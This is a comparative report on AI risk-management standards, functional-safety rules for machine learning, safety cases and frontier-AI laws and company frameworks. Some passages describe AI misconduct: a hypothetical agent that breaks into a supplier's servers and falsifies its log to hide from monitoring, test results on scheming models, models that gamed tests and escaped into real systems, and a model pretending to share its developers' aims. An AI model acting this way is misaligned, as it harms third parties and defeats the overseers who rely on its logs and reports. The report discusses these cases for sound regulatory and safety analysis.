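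The two standards have similar management procedures. The Joint Research Centre found some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 usable in a European standard, and the committee adapted several, including those on leadership, policy and objectives. The October 2025 draft identifies these borrowings in notes, and an annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company can therefore keep its meetings, responsibilities and document control, but has to change their purpose. For example, its managers would review whether the hiring filter complies with the law as well as whether it fills vacancies faster.

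Borrowing has also brought the other meaning of risk into the European text. One clause of the October 2025 draft requires the provider to address risks that could stop the quality management system from achieving its intended results, such as a shortage of skilled staff. This meaning is close to the one in ISO 31000, while a later clause concerns the risks of the AI system itself. A note warns readers not to confuse the processes for handling the two kinds of risk, but the draft defines risk only as the probability and severity of harm, which doesn't fit the clause about staff shortages. The draft has two labelled definitions of "performance", one for management systems and one for AI systems. Doing the same for "risk" would have added only a few lines and avoided the problem.

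### Do the international standards ignore people?

Supporters of the international standards can fairly object that the narrow reading of the hiring example misrepresents those standards. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, to document the results and to consider them in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends considering a system's impact on stakeholders and the environment, and distinguishing the impact on the business from the impact on individuals and on society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a dedicated standard on how to carry out and record such impact assessments.

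The definition in ISO 31000 can also cover harm to other people, because an organisation can make their protection one of its objectives. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 lists common objectives for AI, including fairness, safety and privacy. If the employer adopts fairness as an objective, wrongly rejecting 500 people has a bad effect on that objective even if none of them sues.

This objection answers the charge that the standards ignore people, but it is weaker on what the employer must do next. An employer that counted only its expected claims would not satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, and a competent auditor should notice that nobody had assessed the effects on applicants. The standard requires the employer to consider the results of that assessment, but the employer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its designated managers approve the risk that remains. It could record the 500 wrongful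 rejections, compare them with the saving of 460,000 euros, decide to continue, and probably keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 add no obligation because both contain only guidance.

prEN 18228 also leaves the acceptable level to the provider, so the contrast is smaller than the definitions suggest. An employer with lenient criteria might keep the same filter under either document. The differences lie in what the employer may count and who can overrule it. Under the draft, its savings do not reduce the risk, and society's values are the measure of what is acceptable. The Act also requires it to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, even if the filter already makes money. A market surveillance authority can challenge the result. Certification auditors mainly check that the organisation followed its process.

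A company can use both definitions if it keeps them apart. It can maintain one register of threats to its business and another of harms to people, with some faults appearing in both. Under the classification used earlier, the definitions differ in meaning and lead to some duplicated paperwork, but they do not contradict each other. Europe already has both in its own catalogue. In 2024 JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changes as a European standard, while it was also working on prEN 18228. This is compatible with the rule that European standards must not conflict, because ISO/IEC 23894 only makes recommendations about organisational risk and so imposes nothing that a standard on harm could contradict. Readers can still easily confuse the two on a list of European AI standards, because their titles are nearly the same.

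### What counts as an AI system

The two families of standards also differ on what they apply to. ISO/IEC 22989, the international AI vocabulary that ISO/IEC 23894 uses, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by humans. The AI Act defines it as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". The system may or may not adapt after deployment. Both European drafts copy the Act's definition almost word for word.

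Most machine-learning products satisfy both definitions, but the differences matter for borderline systems. For example, an employer might replace its filter with a single hand-written rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence. Read literally, the ISO/IEC 22989 definition could include this rule because it is an engineered system that makes decisions for a human-defined objective, although a note to the definition refers to AI techniques. According to a recital of the AI Act, the Act's definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. The employer might therefore list the rule in its ISO/IEC 42001 inventory but leave it out of its compliance work for the Act. Conversely, a system that has learned a goal from its training data without anyone specifying it fits the Act's "implicit objectives" more easily than the ISO/IEC definition.

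The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 mixes the two vocabularies. It uses the Act's definition of "AI system", which depends on whether the system infers, but takes its definition of "inference" from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines it as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. A note adds that a premise can be a fact or a rule. The driving-licence check draws a conclusion from a rule and a fact about the applicant, so a reader who combines the two definitions could classify it as an AI system. The Act's recital was meant to prevent that result.

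## Reliability targets in safety engineering and why machine learning strains them

Unlike the European draft on AI risk management, some engineering standards set numerical limits on dangerous failures. The most influential is IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The IEC first published it in 1998, and committees have since derived standards for cars, machinery and process plants from it. Its methods depend on engineers being able to write down what a system should do and then check that it does so. With machine learning, engineers often cannot do this. Industries have responded differently, so one may accept a learned component that another discourages.

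### Reliable but unsafe

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk has the harm-based meaning described in the previous section. Engineers therefore judge reliability against written requirements, and safety by the harm that people could suffer.

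Suppose a hospital uses a model to calculate doses of a painkiller. The model's specification contains only the adult formula, because nobody noticed that the ward also treats small children. For a child of 10 kilograms, the model recommends 500 milligrams when the right dose is 150. It gives the same answer every time, within a tenth of a second, and has not crashed in three years. The model is reliable and meets its requirements, but it endangers the children on the ward. More tests against the same specification would not reveal the problem, because the model does what the specification says. If the specification had required a correct dose for each patient, these doses would count as failures.

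A system can also be unreliable and safe. An infusion pump that stops and sounds an alarm whenever it detects a possible fault is unreliable, but it harms nobody if nurses can take over in time. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working throughout the flight, so they must be reliable to be safe.

AI researchers use "safety" more loosely than engineers do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, found no single concise definition. Some participants meant that a system stays within set limits, such as a speed limit. Others meant that it withstands attackers, or that it can explain its behaviour and limitations to the people around it.

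### Safety integrity levels

Work under IEC 61508 starts with equipment that can hurt someone, such as a chemical reactor. Analysts establish what could go wrong, how often and how badly, and compare that risk with what they consider tolerable. If the risk is too high, they may add a safety function, such as a sensor, controller and valve that together shut off the feed when the pressure rises. How much risk the function must remove determines its safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL applies to that one function, not to the whole plant or product. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the limits for the four levels.

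| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shut-off function with a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range, fails on average once in 200 demands. If the pressure in the reactor rises dangerously once a year, the function reduces the expected rate of hazardous events to one in 200 years. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions reach it.

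The failure rates work best for random hardware failures, such as a worn valve, because engineers can estimate them from records of similar parts. Systematic failures come from design mistakes, such as a programming error, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers cannot give a credible rate for errors they have not found. For software, IEC 61508 therefore lists techniques for avoiding and detecting mistakes, and recommends more of them at higher levels. For example, it highly recommends automated checks for error-prone programming language features at SIL 3 and 4, but not at SIL 1 and 2.

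### Thirty million hours without a failure

A manufacturer could try to skip these techniques and demonstrate the failure rate by testing alone. Suppose it wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a pedestrian detector fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The test has to be long enough that a detector failing exactly once in ten million hours would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing it by luck:

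e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours.

One detector would need about 3,400 years to complete the test. A thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly three and a half years. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and SIL 4 requires ten times as many hours. The result holds only for the version tested and for conditions like those in the test. If the manufacturer retrains the detector after two years, it can't simply carry over the hours already driven, and hours on sunny motorways are weak evidence of how the detector performs on snowy side streets.

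Conventional software could not pass such a test either, so engineers rely on careful specification, code review and redundancy. Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Showing that one channel fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Two fully independent channels of this quality would fail together at most once in a million demands, a rate that would take about three million failure-free demands to show directly. But two neural networks trained on the same photographs may miss the same pedestrian, so a manufacturer can't assume that they are independent.

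### Why learned components fit badly

The lack of a complete specification causes the most trouble. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. In machine learning, the choice of training data largely replaces the specification. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of a goal to detect all pedestrians on the road. Every case this includes, such as a person in a wheelchair, is hard to define. Some sensor standards do define person detection precisely enough to trace, for instance by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a set tolerance.

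A learned component can also fail when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, the camera and processor can work correctly and the program can keep running while the network classifies a pedestrian as a shadow. An attacker can cause such errors by putting stickers on an object, and ordinary image noise may cause them too. Conventional fault detection would miss these errors because it checks for faults such as corrupted memory or a broken cable.

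Inputs can change after testing. A factory may replace a sensor with one that has a slightly different voltage, or the lighting may change with the season. The relationship between input and correct output can also change. TR 5469 describes a model that judges how close a worker may come to a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the safe distance grows, although the sensor readings look the same.

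Repairs are harder to isolate too. An engineer who fixes a conventional program can usually limit the change to one module and test that module separately. Adding night-time images to a neural network's training data to reduce misses in the dark may also change how the network behaves in daylight. Test coverage is also less informative, because tests can execute every line of the program that runs the network and still leave most possible images untried.

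Machine learning and functional safety also define some of the same terms differently. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for a check during training that shows when the model has stopped improving, while in functional safety it means confirming that the finished system meets its safety requirements. A supplier and a car maker could agree in writing that the supplier has "validated" a model and mean different things by it. For "risk", another such term, TR 5469 prints both definitions, one labelled functional and the other organisational.

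Safety engineers faced a similar problem when programmable controllers arrived. Until the 1980s, they had built protection systems from electrical relays. According to Lundteigen, many doubted that software belonged in a safety system, because it was less transparent, harder to verify and easy to change by accident, and its faults could stay hidden for years. The industry responded by developing the methods in IEC 61508. This gives some reason to expect comparable methods for machine learning, but the analogy is imperfect because engineers could read the software, while nobody can yet read most of what a large neural network has learned.

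### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Experts disagree about whether the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, allows AI in safety functions. Lundteigen writes that it does not, and points to four properties that the standard expects of safety software and that learned systems have trouble providing: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an older blog post from a chipmaker, reports more mildly that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Under IEC 61508, developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

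The wording of the entry adds to the uncertainty. The table of software techniques calls it "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which on a literal reading covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system, not a pedestrian detector. Another part of the standard even describes AI as an efficient way to support supervision in a system with several different channels. The committee is reviewing the entry for the next edition. Until then, two assessors could cite the same standard and give opposite answers about the same product.

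Railway engineers have a similar problem with EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, because its table of techniques makes no recommendation for or against machine learning at the lowest integrity level. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment would clarify that the table is mainly about the design of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

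### Seven documents with different answers

Committees are already addressing AI without waiting for the next edition of IEC 61508. The table compares two established car standards with five documents that address AI or autonomous vehicles more directly.

| Document | Core demand | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Prevent harm from faults in a car's electronics and software | Hazard analysis, traceable requirements and tests, hardware failure calculations | Published, second edition 2018 |
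| ISO 21448 | Limit harm from a function that performs too poorly although nothing is broken, or that people foreseeably misuse | Analysis of difficult situations, tests in known situations and a search for unknown ones | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive and meet safety requirements for AI in road vehicles | Data records, tests, monitoring and an assurance argument | Publicly available specification, December 2024 |
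| UL 4600 | Make a complete safety case for an autonomous vehicle | A structured argument with supporting evidence, which an assessor reviews | Published, first edition 2020 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None, as it contains only guidance | Existing safety methods plus extra methods for AI | Technical report, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Apply specified methods when AI is part of a safety function or controls the equipment | Documented processes, methods and system designs | Draft in three parts |
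| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Control how developers train and test models for aviation | Proof that they met objectives for data, training and performance | Draft |

TR 5469 sorts AI by its use and by how well existing methods cover it. Usage level A1 is for AI that can make decisions within a safety function, and A2 is for AI that only supports such a function, for example by diagnosing faults. B1 and B2 cover AI that developers use only while building the function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI is strictly separated from the safety function and cannot affect it.

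The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II they cover only part of the problem, but developers can find additional methods for the rest. For class III no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. A network that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking is at usage level A1, but its class is debatable. It belongs in class II if developers can identify adequate additional methods, and otherwise in class III. The report sets no numerical test for "adequate".

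The classification gives companies a reason to keep AI out of safety functions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns software that shows operators how leaking hydrogen may spread, notes that existing methods are sufficient at level D. This is also the only level that allows a model to keep learning while in use. But level D covers only effects on the safety function. An operator who trusts a wrong prediction could walk into the hydrogen even if a separate gas detector shuts the plant down correctly.

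TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements for companies to use alongside their industry's functional safety standards. BSI says it applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The comment period on the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The October 2026 hydrogen paper still describes the specification as under development.

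Aviation has the most restrictive proposal. In 2019, the engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee. Its review, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), examined whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. The main difficulty is that aviation standards call for developers to trace source code to requirements, and nobody can trace a design produced by training in this way.

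The committee's draft therefore excludes much of the field. According to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It also stops at assurance level C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for level B or A. Level A is the highest level, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

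Machine learning also changes what correctness means in aviation. The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performing at set thresholds and accepting errors. A correct model may therefore make mistakes if they are few enough, whereas a traditional software team would record each one as a defect.

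The first SAE ballot on the document ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's web page for WG-114, the European half of the committee, still lists the document as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in June 2027.

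### A pedestrian detector under three car standards

If a car maker installs a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking, three of these documents apply to that same component.

ISO 26262 deals with faults. The car maker analyses what happens if the detector fails, and rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could prevent an accident. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) cites perception for autonomous driving as an example of ASIL D. The car maker then has to show, among other things, that a damaged memory cell would not silently corrupt the network, for instance because the memory detects and corrects such errors. The car maker also links every safety requirement to a test.

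ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when the hardware and software work as designed. For example, a car's perception network may fail to recognise someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, or the driver may rely on automatic braking and stop watching. The car maker looks for conditions that cause such errors, tests the car under them and searches for others it has not thought of. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) links this work to rare situations and to inputs unlike the training data, both of which learned perception commonly handles poorly.

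ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies the results to the development of the network. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the network's safety requirements from what it must do in the car, the range of inputs it will receive, the safety analyses and the weaknesses that emerge in use. If the ISO 21448 analysis shows that the detector misses cyclists in the dark, the new requirement might be a minimum detection rate for cyclists below a certain light level, with enough night-time images in the training and test data to support it. If the developers find that the network cannot meet a requirement, the car maker has to change the rest of the car, for example by adding radar or limiting the speed at night.

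The three documents complement each other well. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO designed PAS 8800 for use with the other two. A car maker can reuse much of its hazard analysis across all three, and none forbids what another requires.

ISO 26262 is stricter than ISO 21448. It attaches specific methods to each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and sets numerical targets for random hardware failures at the higher levels. ISO 21448 has no such levels and lets the car maker choose and justify its own criteria for acceptable performance. Suppose hardware faults blind a pedestrian detector once in 100 million hours, while darkness, rain and unusual clothing cause a dangerous miss once in 100,000 hours. Together they cause one dangerous failure about every 99,900 hours. Eliminating the hardware faults, which have the strictest numerical target, would extend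 this only to 100,000 hours.

One proposed solution is to surround the network with software that engineers can verify. *Taming Silent Failures* suggests a monitor that checks the network's behaviour against formal rules while the car is driving, and presents it as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and a way to meet several clauses of ISO/PAS 8800. The monitor could notice, for instance, that a pedestrian has vanished between two images. It has more trouble with a pedestrian the network never detected, because the car has no correct answer to compare with. *Science of Safe AI* also notes this limitation of run-time monitoring. A second sensor would help with this more than another rule for checking the same camera's images.

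The differences grow when a supplier sells the same detector to other industries. A car maker may use it in a function rated ASIL D if it can support the safety argument. A manufacturer of driverless forklifts who works under IEC 61508 is, on the milder reading, advised against using AI above SIL 1. An aircraft manufacturer could not use the aviation draft for functions at levels A or B. The three scales do not convert exactly, and the industries differ in what an operator or driver can do after a failure. The rules differ in strictness but do not contradict each other, since the supplier can develop to the most demanding rules or decline to sell to the industry where they apply.

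### Safety cases

In a safety case, developers argue step by step that their system is safe enough for a particular use and environment, and back each step with evidence. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car poses no unacceptable risk to pedestrians in cities at up to 50 kilometres an hour. One of the narrower claims supporting it might be that the detector recognises pedestrians in the dark, and the evidence for that could be a test on 100,000 night-time scenes. The developers also explain why those scenes are representative of the streets where the car will drive, because otherwise a reader has no reason to think that the test result supports the claim.

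According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries, including aviation and healthcare, have since adopted them. Many engineers draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each goal to the strategy and evidence that support it. In 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

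UL 4600 bases its approach to autonomous vehicles on the safety case. It sets out what the case must address and helps assessors check the case's thoroughness in a repeatable way, but it leaves the methods and most of the pass criteria to the manufacturer. Its preface warns that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. This flexibility suits a technology without settled methods, but it lets two manufacturers conform with arguments of different strength. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) combines safety cases with several other standards, including ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving without a driver to take over if the system fails.

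Since 2024, researchers have tried to apply safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Two papers from that year, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justified this partly by the record of safety cases in dangerous industries, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since published sketches of such cases. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method.

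The York researchers' main complaint is that many of the frontier cases start with a finished model and consider whether it is safe to release, relying heavily on tests not finding dangerous abilities. An engineering safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. For a language model, a fuller case would cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the organisation's decisions and monitoring after release. They also criticise one published sketch for attaching evidence directly to a claim, without an argument connecting the two.

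Others doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers have long criticised such cases as "paper safety", and that British military practice requires reassessment until a system is retired. This reply answers Bowen's description of the method well, but it is less effective against Greenblatt's argument, because a company that writes its own case still has a motive to look for favourable evidence, however early it starts.

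The York researchers also acknowledge that a car maker can build its safety case on requirements from ISO 26262, while frontier AI has no comparable standard. Developers also don't know which training decisions reliably prevent a model from deceiving people, so a case that covers the model's whole life may contain little about its early stages. Clymer and colleagues did say that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. The dispute is therefore partly about how much detail researchers can offer now.

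Feakins and colleagues give an example safety case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. They also compare safety integrity levels with the levels that AI companies define for dangerous capabilities, and note that industry standards support safety integrity levels, while the companies' levels rest on voluntary commitments.

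Another difference is that a SIL contains a target failure rate, whereas *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 79 per cent of 210 AI safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass-or-fail proportions, which do not estimate how often harm will occur in use. In one experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent of test cases to under 1 per cent. A tenfold reduction is the minimum that a SIL 1 function provides. But a SIL calculation also requires the frequency of the dangerous situation, and nobody has measured how often a model in ordinary use has an opportunity to scheme.

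## Rules for the most capable AI models compared

No engineering standard sets failure targets for frontier AI, so AI companies and governments have written their own rules. The companies came first, and since 2023 they have published safety frameworks that describe which model abilities they consider dangerous and what precautions they intend to take once a model has them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws therefore resemble the company documents in design. They differ on which models they cover, what counts as a catastrophe and how soon a developer must report an incident.

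### What is in force

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could affect society at large. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help providers meet these duties, and the EU's AI Office published it in July. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the code gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic signed, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to the code while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show compliance another way.

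California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to amend the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align it with California's law. They take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act sets lower fines than the original proposal and does not require third-party audits.

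China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, the third edition in three years, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework is guidance rather than law, but in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to.

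On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, as current. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August, after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI was still classifying new models under the existing framework. Google DeepMind and Meta also have frameworks. All four began as voluntary commitments, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law.

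| | EU Code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, Framework 3.0 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers, service providers and users of AI generally | The company itself |
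| Trigger | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Risk grade, based on field of use, level of intelligence and scale | The company's own capability thresholds |
| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Largely as in California | Technical faults, misuse and wider effects on society, including loss of control | Mainly biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and models that escape oversight |
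| Unacceptable risk | Each provider sets criteria and adds a safety margin | The law defines catastrophic risk, but developers set the thresholds | Largely as in California | Harm to the public, national security or human survival calls for prompt action | Each company decides |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Calls for warning and emergency-response systems | Each company's own procedures |
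| Who checks | AI Office, and usually independent evaluators | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Regulators may use it as a yardstick | Mostly the company, with some outside review |

### A model that only Europe covers

The EU and California both use the amount of computation used in training as a rough indicator of a model's abilities, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives California's threshold as 10²⁶, ten times the EU's.

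For a language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not California's threshold of 10²⁶. In the EU, its developer has to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks, although it may argue that the model poses none. In California, the developer has no duties under SB 53 for this model, however large the company is. It would have none under New York's RAISE Act either. The original version of that act combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model.

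A model can come under SB 53 after release, because the law also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer uses another 8 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ brings it under the law.

In California, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a start-up with $200 million in annual revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations does not have to publish a framework but must still report critical safety incidents. The EU has no such revenue test, but the Code lets small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways. New York originally defined large developers by computation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, it now uses revenue as well.

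Fixed thresholds also become less accurate as training methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a threefold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year. A model below California's threshold could then be as capable as one that the law covers today.

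TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) bases its risk grades on the field of use, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of deployment. A small model that controls a power station could rank above a much larger one that drafts advertisements. These criteria reflect danger more closely than a count of computing operations does, but they require more judgement, so two assessors may grade the same system differently.

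### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose an AI agent is doing routine programming inside the company that developed it. It breaks into a supplier's servers and falsifies its activity log to hide the intrusion from the company's monitoring. Nobody is hurt. The company discovers what happened on Monday 1 March 2027.

The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, so the first report is due on 6 March. It must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its role, the company's response and any advice to the authorities. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it. If the intrusion had caused serious and irreversible disruption to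 critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the first report would have been due on 3 March.

In California, the company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. A break-in that injures nobody and causes limited damage generally isn't one, but this one may qualify because of the falsified log. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that SB 53's definition includes deception by a model, outside of testing, that subverts its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk. If the company concludes that this happened, it has 15 days, until 16 March, to report the incident.

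A company that reports to both authorities by 6 March meets both deadlines, but one that reports on 11 March is on time in California and late in Europe. From 2027 New York adds a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which in this example would expire on 4 March. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe this limit as a marked departure from California's law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would also have set a 72-hour limit.

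The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because each set of rules covers incidents that the other leaves out. Without the falsified log, the company would probably have to report the break-in in Europe but not in California. If the model instead deceives the monitoring system but the company stops it before it reaches the supplier, California may still require a report, because the deception itself can count. Under the Code, this looks more like a "near miss". The company has to keep records of near misses, but they have no deadline of their own. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* adds that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so two signatories could treat the same event differently.

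Incidents during tests are another borderline case. TC260 describes models that exploited weaknesses in a test environment to improve their scores, escaped it and broke into real systems. SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer might argue that its hacking test was such an evaluation, while a regulator could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to make the model deceive its supervisors.

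### How companies set capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do that calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, grouped these precautions into numbered AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, in February 2026, largely replaced this system. The current policy has a table that lists, for each threshold, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. It argues that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

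Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher applies when a model can substitute for the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. For the higher threshold, the damage must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

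OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first of its models to reach this level. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds critical capability levels, whereas OpenAI uses "Critical" only for its top level. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, which it identifies in workshops with internal and external experts.

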